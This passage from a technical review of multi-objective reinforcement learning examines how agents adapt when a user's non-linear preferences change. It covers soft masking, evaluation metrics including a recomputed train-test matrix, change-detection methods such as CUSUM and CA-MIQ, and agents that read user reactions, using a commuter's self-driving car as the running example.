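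Their guarantee also requires a smooth utility function, where a small change in return changes utility only slightly. The commuter's utility is not smooth, because it jumps from zero at a comfort score of 7.49 to the full speed score at 7.5. The algorithm still runs, but a rounding error near the threshold can make it choose the wrong road.

Kim, Suh and colleagues (2026), in *AETDICE*, get a similar result by rewriting the reward. Each step earns the amount by which it raises the utility of everything collected so far:

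$$\tilde{r}_t = u(\mathbf{R}^-_t + \mathbf{r}_t) - u(\mathbf{R}^-_t)$$

For a cook with two fish and one piece of wood, the next piece of wood raises the utility from 0 to 1, so it earns a reward of 1. Over an episode, these rewards add up to the utility of the whole return, if an empty return is worth zero. Ordinary algorithms can then optimise ESR, as long as the agent can observe what it has accumulated. Kim and colleagues use these rewards to learn from recorded data.

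These remedies solve the problem for one utility function. When a linear user's weights change, the agent can multiply its stored value vectors by the new weights. Under ESR, evaluating a policy for a new utility function requires knowing how the policy's returns are distributed, not just their average. The earlier mixture of policies B and C averages (5, 7.5) but was worth only 0.5 to the commuter with a threshold, whereas a policy that returned exactly (5, 7.5) on every trip would be worth 5. Chouaki, Beynier and colleagues (2025) therefore use distributional reinforcement learning, which estimates the distribution of returns, and propose a method that learns several policies for use under ESR. But according to *Soft Forward-Backward Representations for Zero-shot Reinforcement Learning with General Utilities* (2026), most algorithms for non-linear objectives still solve for one objective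 at a time.

### One network for a sequence of utilities

Deschamps and colleagues study an agent whose user has one non-linear utility function after another, $u_1, \dots, u_N$, while the environment stays the same. The agent trains on each for a set number of steps. It has access to the current utility function, but no information about which ones will follow or when the sequence will end. It keeps no record of earlier utility functions, and it must use a single neural network of fixed size for all of them.

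They rule out storing a policy for each utility because the number of policies might grow without limit. A finite coverage set is enough for users with linear preferences in standard problems, but users with non-linear preferences may need infinitely many policies. DPMORL, a 2023 method for ESR, stores a complete network for every utility function it trains on, so it can't share what it learns between them. Ruling out stored policies is reasonable for an agent that will encounter hundreds of different utilities, but it is stricter than necessary for a commuter who alternates between ordinary days and emergencies, since a car could easily store two networks.

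Deschamps and colleagues choose ESR because a good trip under one utility function can't make up for a bad trip under another. This is right for the commuter's comfort threshold, but it may not cover everything they care about. Mertens, Alegre and colleagues (2026), in *It's a matter of timescale*, argue that one user can have non-linear preferences over several periods at once. Their example is a company that assigns workers to tasks with toxic substances. A large dose in one day can cause immediate harm, while a month's total dose and a low average dose over years can each cause a different harm. ESR with month-long episodes would address only the monthly total. The commuter might likewise object to a single violent stop, to an uncomfortable trip and to a high fuel bill for the year.

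The setting also doesn't require the agent to notice or infer the change in preferences, since the user supplies the complete new utility function, as Meinert and colleagues point out. The list of objectives is fixed too. *Continual Multi-Objective Reinforcement Learning via Reward Model Rehearsal* allows new objectives and trains a model of the old rewards so that the agent can keep pursuing objectives whose reward signals have disappeared, but it covers only linear preferences.

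### Learning from the utility of a whole episode

To learn each utility function, the agent uses *expected utility policy gradient* (EUPG), which Roijers and colleagues introduced in 2018. It avoids the Bellman update by learning only from complete episodes:

1. The policy network takes the state $s_t$, the accumulated reward $\mathbf{R}^-_t$ and the time $t$, and outputs a probability for each action.
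2. The agent completes an episode by drawing actions from these probabilities.
3. It applies the utility function to the return of the whole episode.
4. It adjusts the network to make the actions it took more likely, in proportion to that utility.

The loss function is

$$L = -\sum_t u(\mathbf{R}^-_t + \mathbf{R}^+_t)\, \log \pi(a_t \mid s_t, \mathbf{R}^-_t, t)$$

Roijers and colleagues use the accumulated reward both as an input to the policy and in the loss, and they tested each use by removing it, with 16 runs per version. In the fish-and-wood task, policies that could observe the accumulated reward did much better than those that could not. When the loss counted only future rewards, the agent learned slightly faster at first but soon stopped improving, and the full method slowly overtook it. In a random task with 100 states and four objectives, counting past rewards in the loss was essential,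 but letting the policy observe them made little difference to final performance. The cook in the fish-and-wood task needs to remember how many fish there are, whereas the rewards in the random task have little structure for a policy to exploit.

EUPG is simple, but its learning signal is crude. Since $\mathbf{R}^-_t + \mathbf{R}^+_t$ is the return of the whole episode at every step, each action in a trip gets the same credit, even a bad turn in an otherwise good trip. If the utility is zero, so is the loss, and the agent learns nothing from the trip. A car that has never reached a comfort score of 7.5 would have to reach it by chance before it could start to learn. *Multi-objective utility actor critic with utility critic for nonlinear utility function* (2025) lists high variance, many settings to tune and slow learning among EUPG's weaknesses.

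### Turning a utility function into a mask

EUPG's network has no input for the utility function, so it can't change its behaviour until it has trained on the new one. With linear utilities, the designer can simply add the weights as an input. A non-linear utility function has no such short description. Deschamps and colleagues approximate it with a grid of numbers, then use the grid to strengthen or weaken connections in the network. They call this *utility-based soft masking*:

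1. The agent rescales each objective to run from 0 to 1, using the lowest and highest returns possible.
2. It divides the space of returns into a grid, with $r$ equal intervals for each of the $d$ objectives. This gives $r^d$ cells.
3. It computes the average utility in each cell, which is also between 0 and 1.
4. It writes these averages out as a list, adds ones until there is a number for every weight in a layer of the network, and arranges the list in the shape of the layer's weight matrix $W$. The result is the mask $M$.
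5. It multiplies each weight by the corresponding entry of the mask whenever it uses the network.

The output of a layer with input $\mathbf{x}$ is then

$$\sigma\big((M \odot W)\,\mathbf{x} + \mathbf{b}\big)$$

where $\odot$ multiplies matching entries, $\mathbf{b}$ is a vector of constants that the network learns, and σ is the layer's usual non-linear function. The entries of one in the mask leave some weights at full strength for every user, so the network also has a shared part.

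Suppose speed and comfort both run from 0 to 10, and utility is speed rescaled to run from 0 to 1 if comfort is at least 7.5, and zero otherwise. On a four-by-four grid, the four cells with comfort above 7.5 have average utilities of 0.125, 0.375, 0.625 and 0.875. The other twelve cells have zero utility, so their weights are inactive. If the commuter lowers the minimum comfort to 2.5 in an emergency, eight more cells become active and the original four stay the same. The car keeps using the weights it trained on ordinary days and adds those for the eight new cells.

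The mask also protects what the network has learned. Because the mask multiplies the weights, it also multiplies the changes that training makes to them. Training on ordinary days therefore leaves the eight emergency-only weights unchanged, though it can still alter the weights that both situations share. The agent does this without storing anything about the emergency.

Deschamps and colleagues compare masking with two established methods for limiting forgetting. *Elastic weight consolidation* adds a penalty to the loss,

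$$\frac{\lambda}{2}\sum_i F_i\,(\theta_i - \theta_i^*)^2$$

where $\theta_i$ is a parameter of the network, $\theta_i^*$ is its value after earlier training, $F_i$ is an estimate of how much it mattered for the earlier tasks, and λ sets the strength of the penalty. *Context-dependent gating* switches off a fixed, random set of the network's units for each task. Two similar tasks share no more units than two unrelated ones, and the agent has to remember which units belong to which task. With utility-based masks, similar utilities automatically share more of the network.

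Some earlier evidence supports masks that weaken connections instead of switching them on or off. *Lifelong Reinforcement Learning with Modulating Masks* (2022) found that on-off masks performed poorly on ten robot-manipulation tasks and graded ones did much better. The best masking methods also clearly beat elastic weight consolidation. However, the agent learned those masks by practising each task, whereas Deschamps and colleagues compute theirs directly from the utility function.

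The main limitation is the grid's resolution, because the grid can't have more cells than the layer has weights. A layer with 64 × 64 weights allows 64 intervals per objective for two objectives, 16 for three, and only four for six. A coarse grid can obscure an important threshold. With two intervals per objective, the commuter who requires 7.5 for comfort has the same mask as someone who requires only 5 but values speed half as much. The loss still uses the exact utility function, so the car could learn to serve either person, but training for one would overwrite what it had learned for the other.

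The agent also needs to know the lowest and highest possible returns in advance. Deschamps and colleagues note that non-linear methods commonly assume this, but the assumption is awkward for an agent that starts without preparation.

### Results on four tasks

For their experiments, Deschamps and colleagues generate random utility functions by filling a grid with random numbers, arranged so that a cell never has a lower utility than one that is worse on every objective. In Deep Sea Treasure, the submarine game, the agent learns three such utilities in sequence. In Four Room, where it walks through four rooms and collects three types of shape, it learns 20. The other tasks are Minecart and a larger version of the fruit tree, which has 128 leaves, six nutrients and a sequence of 20 utilities.

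The table shows the *final expected utility*. After training on the whole sequence, the agent acts for a separate set of random utility functions (30 in Deep Sea Treasure and 100 in the other tasks), and the score is its average utility. All four methods use EUPG.

| Task | EUPG alone | With weight consolidation | With gating | With soft masking |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Deep Sea Treasure | 0.420 | not reported | not reported | 0.460 |
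| Four Room | 0.514 | 0.584 | 0.638 | 0.768 |
| Minecart | 0.832 | 0.781 | 0.839 | 0.871 |
| Fruit Tree | 0.269 | 0.380 | 0.265 | 0.270 |

The strongest evidence for soft masking comes from Four Room, where soft masking scored 0.768, 20% higher than the next-best method. That score is also 20% higher than soft masking's average over training (0.642), so the agent became better at serving users it had not encountered before. On the same comparison, gating improved by about 4%, and the other two methods finished slightly below their averages.

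In Minecart the advantage was much smaller, and weight consolidation did worse than EUPG alone. Deschamps and colleagues think a penalty for moving away from old network settings is too restrictive in this more complex task, because few settings suit several utilities.

In Fruit Tree, the agents trained with all four methods settled on a choice that suited the first utility and hardly changed their behaviour for the remaining 19. Weight consolidation scored highest because its agent got stuck at a better leaf. This advantage seems to have little to do with remembering earlier preferences, since Deschamps and colleagues saw similar gains from other standard penalties, including one that encourages more random behaviour. Adding weight consolidation to soft masking also improved soft masking's results. The problem is probably exploration, because an agent can't undo a wrong turn and has to choose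 among 128 leaves with little indication of where each turn leads.

The comparisons have two weaknesses. First, Deschamps and colleagues report neither error bars nor the number of runs, which matters because EUPG's results vary so much. The gap in Four Room is probably too large to be due to chance, but chance could explain the gaps in Minecart and Deep Sea Treasure. Second, the policies trained with EUPG alone or with weight consolidation receive no information about the current utility, so they can't respond to a change without more training. A fairer baseline would receive a coarse version of the grid as an ordinary input. Deschamps and colleagues argue that such an input becomes too large with many objectives, but it should be feasible with two or three. Without that test, it isn't clear how much of the gain comes from the mask and how much from having information about the current utility.

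The experiments also don't show that the agent could handle the emergency that motivates the work, in which a passenger must get to the hospital and has no time to wait while the car relearns. The agent practises each new utility for many episodes, and Deschamps and colleagues don't report how well it does on the first episode after a change. The scores on unseen utilities are the closest evidence, because the agent switches to a new mask and acts without further training. But these scores are averages over random utilities, and a car could do well on average but still fail when a passenger in an emergency has extreme preferences. The passenger would also have to give the car a complete utility function during the emergency.

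### Regret and recovery time

The most direct measure of adaptation is regret, the total utility lost. Recovery time is the number of episodes after a change before the agent's performance is close to the best possible. The two measures can rank agents differently. Suppose one car continues with policy C for three trips after the emergency weights (0.9, 0.1) take effect, then switches to A. Another switches to B immediately but uses it for seven trips before finding A. The first car recovers sooner, but its regret is 16.8, while the second car's is 15.4. If the emergency lasts for only one trip, the first car loses 5.6 and the second loses 2.2. Regret is the better measure for the hospital trip, while recovery time is more informative when a change is permanent.

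Both measures require knowing the best achievable utility, which is often unknown for non-linear preferences in a complex task. Deschamps and colleagues report raw utilities instead. These are harder to interpret, because a score of 0.27 could be poor or nearly perfect, depending on the highest score possible in the environment.

### The train-test matrix

Most of their other measures come from a *train-test matrix*. After training on each utility, the agent acts for every utility in the sequence. The entry $U_{i,j}$ is its average utility on $u_j$ after it has trained on $u_1$ to $u_i$. Entries on the diagonal show how well the agent serves the user it has just trained for. Those below the diagonal concern earlier preferences, and those above it concern preferences still to come. Deschamps and colleagues print the full matrices for Deep Sea Treasure:

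| Trained up to | EUPG: $u_1$ | $u_2$ | $u_3$ | Soft masking: $u_1$ | $u_2$ | $u_3$ |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| $u_1$ | 0.41 | 0.33 | 0.34 | 0.42 | 0.34 | 0.33 |
| $u_2$ | 0.40 | 0.33 | 0.30 | 0.40 | 0.34 | 0.32 |
| $u_3$ | 0.46 | 0.38 | 0.38 | 0.49 | 0.40 | 0.41 |

They define four measures:

- *Final average utility* is the mean of the last row, so it shows how well the fully trained agent serves every user in the sequence.
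- *Running average utility* is the mean of all entries on or below the diagonal.
- *Forward transfer* is the mean of all entries above the diagonal.
- *Backward transfer* is the mean of $U_{i,j} - U_{j,j}$ over all entries below the diagonal, which is the change in performance on a utility since the agent finished training on it.

For EUPG, for example, backward transfer is

$$\frac{(0.40 - 0.41) + (0.46 - 0.41) + (0.38 - 0.33)}{3} = 0.03$$

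Recomputing all four from the matrices gives these results. The printed values probably come from unrounded entries, so small differences are expected.

| Measure | EUPG, recomputed | EUPG, printed | Masking, recomputed | Masking, printed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Final average utility | 0.407 | 0.340 | 0.433 | 0.356 |
| Running average utility | 0.393 | 0.393 | 0.410 | 0.411 |
| Forward transfer | 0.323 | 0.325 | 0.330 | 0.330 |
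| Backward transfer | 0.030 | 0.026 | 0.037 | 0.041 |

Three of the measures agree to within rounding, but the final average does not. The printed values instead match the mean of the last column (0.340 for EUPG and 0.353 for soft masking), which shows performance on $u_3$ at each stage of training. The simplest explanation is that somebody confused rows with columns when computing this measure, although it isn't possible to tell from the published numbers where the mistake occurred. The correction doesn't change the ranking, but it increases soft masking's lead from 0.016 to 0.027.

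The same error probably affects the Fruit Tree results. No matrix is available for that task, but the running average and forward transfer together cover every entry of the matrix exactly once. With 20 utilities, the running average covers 210 entries and forward transfer covers 190. For EUPG the printed values are 0.277 and 0.260, so the mean of the whole matrix is

$$\frac{210 \times 0.277 + 190 \times 0.260}{400} \approx 0.269$$

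If the agent's behaviour never changed, every row would be the same and the final average utility would also be about 0.269, but the printed value is 0.140. The mean of the last column could easily be that low if the leaf where the agent got stuck suited the twentieth user badly. This inference assumes that the agent was completely stuck. The published figures don't allow a similar check for Four Room.

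The matrix also shows why positive backward transfer can be misleading. Both agents did better on $u_1$ after training on $u_3$ than immediately after training on $u_1$. The later utilities may have taught them something useful about the first, or the agents may just have needed more practice at the game. All the utilities reward more treasure and less time, so an agent that was still learning to play would improve on all of them with practice. Separating the two explanations would require another agent trained on $u_1$ for the same total time.

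### When an agent that has stopped learning scores well

For example, two agents might face three utilities in turn. The first stops learning after $u_1$ and scores 0.8, 0.5 and 0.2 on the three utilities at every stage. The second keeps learning. It scores 0.8, 0.3 and 0.1 after training on $u_1$; 0.6, 0.8 and 0.2 after $u_2$; and 0.5, 0.6 and 0.8 after $u_3$.

| Measure | Stops learning | Continues to learn |
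|---|---|---|
| Average on the current utility (diagonal) | 0.50 | 0.80 |
| Final average utility | 0.50 | 0.63 |
| Running average utility | 0.60 | 0.68 |
| Forward transfer | 0.30 | 0.20 |
| Backward transfer | 0.00 | −0.23 |

The second agent is much better for the user, who always gets 0.8 once the agent has trained. But the first agent has better forward and backward transfer. Its backward transfer is zero because it never changes and so can't forget. Its forward transfer is positive because this measure averages utilities, which are never negative here, without subtracting what the agent would have scored without any training. Deschamps and colleagues mention earlier advice to compare average utility first and use transfer only to separate agents with similar averages, which would correctly favor the second agent here.

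However, average utility is biased toward early results, because the first of 20 utilities is included in all 20 running averages and the last is included in only one. Deschamps and colleagues point out that an agent stuck on a policy that suits the first few users can therefore look better than it is.

These problems also occur in practice, as the results on Fruit Tree show. All four methods had positive forward transfer there, between 0.260 and 0.368, and backward transfer of almost exactly zero. Deschamps and colleagues plotted the agents' utility over time and noticed that the agents were stuck, which can't be seen from the transfer scores. They deserve credit for reporting this failure.

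A better warning sign may be the difference between an agent's final expected utility and its average expected utility during training. If the difference is close to zero, training has not affected performance on unseen utilities. In Fruit Tree, soft masking scored 0.270 on both. EUPG alone shows the same pattern in Minecart, with 0.831 on average, 0.832 at the end and backward transfer of 0.000, so it may also have been stuck. If so, a policy that ignores the user's changes can score 0.83 in Minecart, and the benefit of adapting is at most the 0.04 by which soft masking beat it. The sign isn't conclusive, because an agent that learned to serve every possible user while training on the first utility would also show no further change.

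Meinert and colleagues point out that an agent can appear stable simply because it has stopped updating. It can also lose *plasticity*, the ability to learn new things, as the effects of earlier training accumulate in its network. They describe a *stability gap* too, in which performance on earlier tasks drops sharply during a transition and later recovers. A train-test matrix misses this gap because it records performance only after the agent has finished training on each utility. If a car drove badly for the first 20 trips after every change and then recovered, its matrix would look the same as that of a car that adapted at once.

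It would also be useful to compare each agent with a copy that stops learning after the first utility function. If the frozen copy matches the original on some measure, we can learn little about adaptation from that measure. For the commuter, the most important figure is the utility of the first few trips after each change, reported separately for the most extreme changes, because a car that averages 0.8 after a month of practice may still have scored close to zero on an earlier trip to the hospital.

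## Noticing that the user's priorities have changed

The agents in the previous section receive each new utility function as soon as it applies. But a commuter on the way to a hospital may be too distracted to tell the car that their priorities have changed. The car then has to infer from indirect evidence that its usual policy no longer suits the passenger.

### Where the evidence comes from

An explicit message from the user is the clearest evidence, because it can announce the change and state the new priorities at once. But people can't always send one, and it may be hardest to send just when their priorities change. Ghose, Gitelson and colleagues (2025), in *I've Changed My Mind*, imagine a mason and a robot laying bricks until a rainstorm drives the crew indoors to install drywall. The site is too noisy for a spoken update, so the robot's only evidence is that the mason now reaches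 for drywall screws. In assistive care, *The Dilemma of Decision-Making in the Real World* (2024) points out, an illness can change how a person wants a task done and also make it hard for them to speak.

A correction, such as the commuter choosing a faster route on the car's screen, takes some effort, so it rarely happens by accident. It also indicates what the user wants instead. However, it may apply to only one decision. For example, a passenger who overrules one turn may know that the road is closed.

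Ordinary actions can also reveal a change of goal. Ghose and colleagues built a robot that cooks with a person and compares the person's actions with stored ways to complete each recipe. Some past actions may be left over from an abandoned recipe, so the robot tracks several subsets of them and infers a change only when no subset fits any recipe. It then looks for past actions that could still be useful, discarding the most specialised ones first. The robot also does the steps that many recipes share, which leaves the person with the steps that reveal the goal.

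Ghose and colleagues simulated switches between all 870 ordered pairs of 30 recipes. Their robot settled on the new recipe sooner than an earlier method that relies on a short history of actions, even when the simulated cook made a mistake on 10% of steps. They also ran one demonstration on a physical robot, in which a researcher switched from a smoothie to a parfait. The robot detected the switch when yogurt went into the glass instead of the blender, while the earlier method struggled until the final step. But the cook announced each action aloud, so conditions were much less noisy than on the building site. Recipes are also easier to tell apart than preference weights. Adding chocolate rules out a salad, but hardly anything a commuter does rules out weights of (0.3, 0.7), so the car has to rely on probabilities.

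A frown or a sigh takes the user no effort, and the car can detect it during the trip. It is also the most ambiguous signal, because it doesn't show what is wrong or whether the car is the cause.

A fall in success can signal a change in priorities only if the agent's score depends on the user's current priorities. If the commuter's weights change while the car drives with policy C, its returns stay at (2, 9), so the reward vector doesn't show the change. The car would need a measure of the commuter's satisfaction, which recommender systems often have for their users. The system in *Contextual-Bandit Based Personalized Recommendation with Time-Varying User Interests* (2020) predicts a user's feedback and compares the prediction with the feedback in a window of recent interactions. If the average gap exceeds a threshold, the system restarts learning for that type of recommendation, using only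 the data in the window. Otherwise it pools old and new data.

An event in the environment can alert the agent before it has done anything wrong, without the user saying or doing anything. *Learning Preferences for Interactive Autonomy* (2022) models a user with several preference modes and learns how the behaviour of other agents moves the user between them. For example, a reckless driver nearby might make a passenger care more about safety. This works for events that have a fairly regular effect on preferences. A phone call can change the user's priorities if someone has to go to hospital, but most phone calls don't.

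### How many objections are enough

Suppose the commuter objects on 10% of trips when the car's policy suits them and on 80% after their weights change to the emergency weights, (0.9, 0.1). Before any objection, the car assigns a probability of 1% to a change having happened. After $k$ objections in a row, Bayes' rule gives

$$P(\text{change}) = \frac{0.01 \times 0.8^k}{0.01 \times 0.8^k + 0.99 \times 0.1^k}$$

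The table shows this probability and the policy with the highest expected utility. The last column shows how much expected utility the car would gain on the next trip if it first asked the passenger and got a correct answer.

| Objections in a row | Probability of a change | Best policy | Gain from asking |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1% | C | 0.06 |
| 1 | 7% | B | 0.35 |
| 2 | 39% | B | 0.99 |
| 3 | 84% | A | 0.45 |

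The car should leave C once the probability of an emergency exceeds about 6%, so one objection, though weak evidence, is just enough to justify switching to B. The car should wait for the third objection before choosing A. Trips without objections are also evidence, since the probability of an emergency falls from 39% to 13% if the passenger doesn't object on the third trip.

Switching to B, the cautious policy, limits the loss but slows detection. B suits an ordinary day almost as well as C does and suits an emergency much better, so the passenger may object less often in an emergency than they would have under C. If the passenger's objection rates under B were 15% on an ordinary day and 30% in an emergency, each objection would only double the odds of a change, instead of multiplying them by eight.

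Asking is most useful when the car is very unsure. If a question annoys the passenger as much as losing 0.2 points of utility, the car should ask after one objection but not before. If it annoys them as much as losing 0.5 points, the car should wait for two. These figures cover only one trip, and the answer is more useful if it stays true for several. For the hospital trip, a short question ("Are you in a hurry?") seems clearly better than waiting for more objections. But at either level of annoyance, asking before every trip would lose more utility than it gained.

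### Delay against false alarms

Suppose instead that the car can't ask and has only policies A and C. It switches from C to A after a fixed number of objections in a row, and switches back by the same rule if the alarm was false. Each trip with C after a real change adds 5.6 to the loss, and each trip with A after a false alarm adds 2.8. The last two columns show the total loss per change, including the loss from false alarms before the change.

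| Objections needed | Ordinary trips before a false alarm | Trips to detect a change | Loss, one change per 100 trips | Loss, one change per 1,000 trips |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10 | 1.3 | 38 | 318 |
| 2 | 110 | 2.8 | 23 | 86 |
| 3 | 1,110 | 4.8 | 28 | 39 |

Requiring two objections works best if the commuter's priorities change once every 100 trips, but requiring three is better if they change once every 1,000 trips. A designer therefore needs some idea of how often users change their minds to choose a good threshold. None of these rules helps with a single urgent trip, because the car can't count an objection to that trip until it has driven at least part of it.

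Counting objections in a row also wastes evidence. *CUSUM*, a standard procedure in the statistics of change detection, keeps a running total:

$$S_n = \max\left(0,\; S_{n-1} + \log \frac{P(\text{observation} \mid \text{change})}{P(\text{observation} \mid \text{no change})}\right)$$

For the commuter, an objection adds 2.08 and a quiet trip subtracts 1.50. With an alarm threshold of 6, three objections in a row still trigger the alarm. Two objections, a quiet trip and two more objections also trigger it, because they total 6.81. The rule that requires three in a row would start counting again after the quiet trip. *Sequential (Quickest) Change Detection* (2021) contrasts CUSUM with the Shewhart chart, which ignores past observations, and finds that using past observations helps most when the change is small.

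No procedure can eliminate the trade-off between false alarms and delay. When false alarms are rare, CUSUM has the smallest worst-case delay for a given average time between them, as *Quickest Change Detection Approach to Optimal Control in Markov Decision Processes* (2016) explains. The delay is longer when each observation provides less information. If the commuter's objection rate rose from 10% to only 20% instead of 80%, each trip would provide about a thirtieth as much information, so detection would take roughly 30 times as long for the same rate of false alarms.

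However, missing a small change does less harm. At a speed weight of 0.4, an agent that stays with C instead of switching to B loses only 0.4 per trip.

### Detectors on noisy rewards

The commuter's objection rates are constant until the change, but an agent's rewards can fluctuate even when preferences don't change, for example because the agent is exploring. In *Online Change-point Detection for Cooperative Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning*, Saberi Khomami and Vassileva (2026) measured how well detectors work despite such noise. One agent in their task sees the colour of a goal and messages another, which must move to the right landmark. Halfway through 40,000 episodes, the reward changes so that the landmark farthest from the original goal becomes the target.

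Researchers compared three versions of a detector that tests whether recent values differ from slightly older ones. The first version receives the raw returns, and the second receives a moving average of eight returns. The third, *Patterns of Past Rewards* (PPR), receives a measure of how sharply that moving average has been changing. The results are averages over three runs.

| Detector input | Delay (episodes) | False alarms before the change |
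|---|---|---|
| Moving average | 104 | 298 |
| PPR | 251 | 11 |
| Raw returns | 18,424 (detected in one run of three) | 0 |

The moving average's detection delay, though the shortest, means very little. That detector raised 298 alarms in the 20,000 episodes before the change, or about one every 67 episodes, so an alarm within about 100 episodes of the change would be likely even if the detector did not respond to it. PPR's delay is better evidence because its false alarms were about 1,900 episodes apart, but it is still imprecise, with a standard deviation of 196 episodes over the three runs.

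PPR also can't distinguish a change of objective from a change in the environment. When Saberi Khomami and Vassileva changed the landmarks' colours but kept the goal the same, PPR's average delay was 262 episodes, almost the same as before. In the car example, such an alarm could mean either roadworks or an emergency, and the car would need other evidence to decide which.

*Dynamic Detection of Relevant Objectives and Adaptation to Preference Drifts* (2024) tests whether regularly discarding old preference data can replace detecting changes in preference. The setting is interactive optimisation, where an algorithm repeatedly consults a user while searching for good solutions. Resetting the preference data after every interaction gave worse results in all cases. The detection method's advantage over the alternatives grew with the size of the simulated preference changes.

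All these detectors look for a fairly abrupt change, whereas real preferences usually drift. *PEARL* (2026) includes a test in which the preferences of 75% of users gradually reverse over three rounds of training and then stay fixed. Every method did worse during the drift. PEARL, which explores during the drift, overtook a greedy method only in the fourth round and finished 3.6 points ahead. Exploration helped because the preferences settled. The test doesn't show whether it would help with a user whose preferences never stop drifting.

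### CA-MIQ

CA-MIQ (Context-Aware Max-Information Q-learning) combines a detector with a plan for what to do after an alarm. Panagopoulos, Perrusquía and Guo (2025) designed it for search-and-rescue robots. In their example, the discovery of a gas leak suddenly makes assessing a hazard more important than checking on a victim. Their paper, *Learning What Matters Now*, is unrelated to the paper of the same name by Cao and colleagues.

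The agent has two *critics*, which are tables of estimated action values. The extrinsic critic learns from the rewards of the task, as in ordinary Q-learning. The intrinsic critic learns from a bonus with three parts:

- a novelty bonus of $\beta_1/\sqrt{N(s,a)}$, where $N(s,a)$ is the number of times the agent has tried action $a$ in state $s$;
- a location bonus of $\beta_2/\sqrt{N_{\text{info}}(s)}$ at places that hold information, which also shrinks with the number of visits;
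- an alignment bonus of $\beta_3$ for collecting information in the current order of priority, and a penalty of $\beta_4$ for collecting it out of order.

With probability ε the agent takes the action that the intrinsic critic rates highest, and otherwise it follows the extrinsic critic. Its exploration is therefore directed towards information, whereas an ordinary Q-learning agent explores at random. When priorities change, the agent goes through these steps:

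1. It registers the change, either because an operator announces it or because its success at collecting information has fallen significantly.
2. It doubles ε, up to a maximum, and lets the increase fade over about 50 episodes.
3. It halves the values of all information-collecting actions in both critics. What it has learned about moving around stays intact.

The test environment is a 4 × 4 grid with ditches. The agent must collect three items of information in the right order and then reach a victim. Panagopoulos and colleagues ran 100 training sessions of 5,000 episodes. In one scenario the order changes from X, Y, Z to Y, Z, X at episode 1,700. In another it changes again, to Z, X, Y, at episode 3,500.

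| Agent | Mission success, one change | Mission success, two changes | Runs that recovered |
|---|---|---|---|
| Q-learning | 18.5% | 12.3% | 0% |
| Q-learning with a temporary increase in exploration | 18.2% | 13.1% | 0% |
| CA-MIQ | 65.9% | 50.2% | 100% |

CA-MIQ took an average of 685 episodes to recover from a single change and 766 in the scenario with two changes. A commuter who makes two trips a day would take almost a year to make 685 trips. A car with stored policies would recover far faster because it only has to select another policy.

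Panagopoulos and colleagues attribute CA-MIQ's performance to the temporary exploration and the partial reset. Their own ablation, in which they removed one component at a time from the agent in the scenario with two changes, doesn't support this:

| Version | Mission success | Recovery time (episodes) |
|---|---|---|
| Full CA-MIQ | 50.2% | 766 |
| No temporary exploration | 49.2% | 780 |
| No partial reset | 49.3% | 777 |
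| No alignment or location bonus | 47.3% | 809 |
| No novelty bonus | 34.4% | 851 |

The steps that respond to an alarm add about one percentage point each, while the novelty bonus, which is always active, adds almost 16. One likely reason is that ε falls linearly from 1.0 to 0.1 over the 5,000 episodes, so at the first change the agent still explores on about 69% of its steps and has little need to explore more. The temporary increase in exploration might help much more in an agent that had finished training and rarely explored.

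The experiment doesn't test the detector either. The changes came at fixed episodes, and Panagopoulos and colleagues don't report how long detection took or how often the detector missed changes or raised false alarms. They say the boosted Q-learning agent increases its exploration immediately after a change, which it could do only if it had access to the time of the change. CA-MIQ also had the new order of priorities from the start, because the alignment bonus depends on it. The researchers list better detection "without requiring explicit signals" as a future improvement. The results are therefore evidence about how quickly an agent can relearn after a known change, though most of the gain comes from better exploration in general.

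### Reading the user's reactions

Harland, Vamplew and colleagues (2024), in *Adaptive Alignment*, propose an agent that relies on the user's reactions and doesn't relearn anything. It is a version of the review-and-adjust scenario in which the agent does the reviewing:

1. The agent learns a set of policies for different preferences before it meets the user.
2. It starts with a default policy, or with one based on what it knows about the user. For example, it might give a brief reply to a question asked by voice.
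3. After acting, it observes the user's face and voice, and compares the reaction with what it has just done.
4. If the reaction suggests a mismatch, it updates its estimate of the user's preferences and selects another trained policy.

For the update, Harland and colleagues suggest a formula that adjusts the priority of each objective $i$ by

$$\Delta_i = \alpha_i\, \hat{\zeta}\,(R_i^{\text{observed}} - R_i^{\text{ideal}}) - \tau_i$$

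where $\hat{\zeta}$ is the reaction on a standardised scale, $\alpha_i$ sets the size of the adjustment and $\tau_i$ is an activation threshold. Suppose the car drives with C, which returns (2, 9), and the ideal return is (9, 9). The passenger frowns, so $\hat{\zeta}$ is −1. With $\alpha_i = 0.1$ and no threshold, the priority of speed rises by 0.7 and that of comfort stays the same. The weights go from (0.3, 0.7) to (1.0, 0.7), or about (0.59, 0.41) after rescaling, and the car switches to B.

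The formula raises the priority of whichever objective is furthest from its ideal. This is reasonable if the car caused the frown, but if the passenger frowned at an email, the car would drive faster needlessly. Harland and colleagues therefore want a model that interprets reactions in context, using the outcome of the action, the preferences of typical users and the history with this user. They also suggest moving step by step to neighbouring policies, which should seem more stable to the user but would take longer to respond to a large change.

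The proposal assumes first that a model can detect a mismatch and attribute it to the right objective, and second that the agent can use the model's output to find a better policy. Harland and colleagues test neither assumption. The second is safer. Agents can already select policies for given weights, so it should hold if the estimate of the preferences is good. The harder question is whether a machine can get that estimate from a face or a voice.

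### The cat, the table and the apology

*AI apology* (Harland, Dazeley and colleagues, 2023) describes a simulated robot that collects rubbish in a living room. The robot should also avoid leaving a table out of place and running over a cat's tail, but it can't collect the rubbish without doing at least one of these. It trains with different priorities for 4,000 episodes and then stops learning.

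A simulated user cares about the table, the cat, both or neither. When the user becomes upset, the robot looks for an objective that has just gone wrong. It acknowledges the harm, explains which action caused it and promises to avoid it in future. To keep the promise, it raises that objective's threshold, the minimum score it tries to reach before pursuing anything else.

The robot's accuracy at identifying the offence varied widely between users and room layouts:

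| User cares about | Layout A: accuracy | Layout A: apologies | Layout B: accuracy | Layout B: apologies |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Table | 94% | 345 | 24% | 12 |
| Cat | 9% | 86 | 99% | 78 |
| Both | 40% | 345 | 99% | 800 |

High accuracy didn't always lead to better behaviour. In layout B, the robot serving the user who cared about both objectives ran over the cat's tail and apologised in all 800 episodes. It correctly identified what was wrong, but its priorities favoured the route that spared the table.

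For users with a single concern, the behaviour improved by a statistically significant amount in both layouts, but the robot sometimes did worse at its main task. In layout A, a robot that had apologised for moving the table often avoided moving it again by not collecting the rubbish at all. Harland and colleagues consider this desirable when the harm is serious, but it seems excessive for a displaced table.

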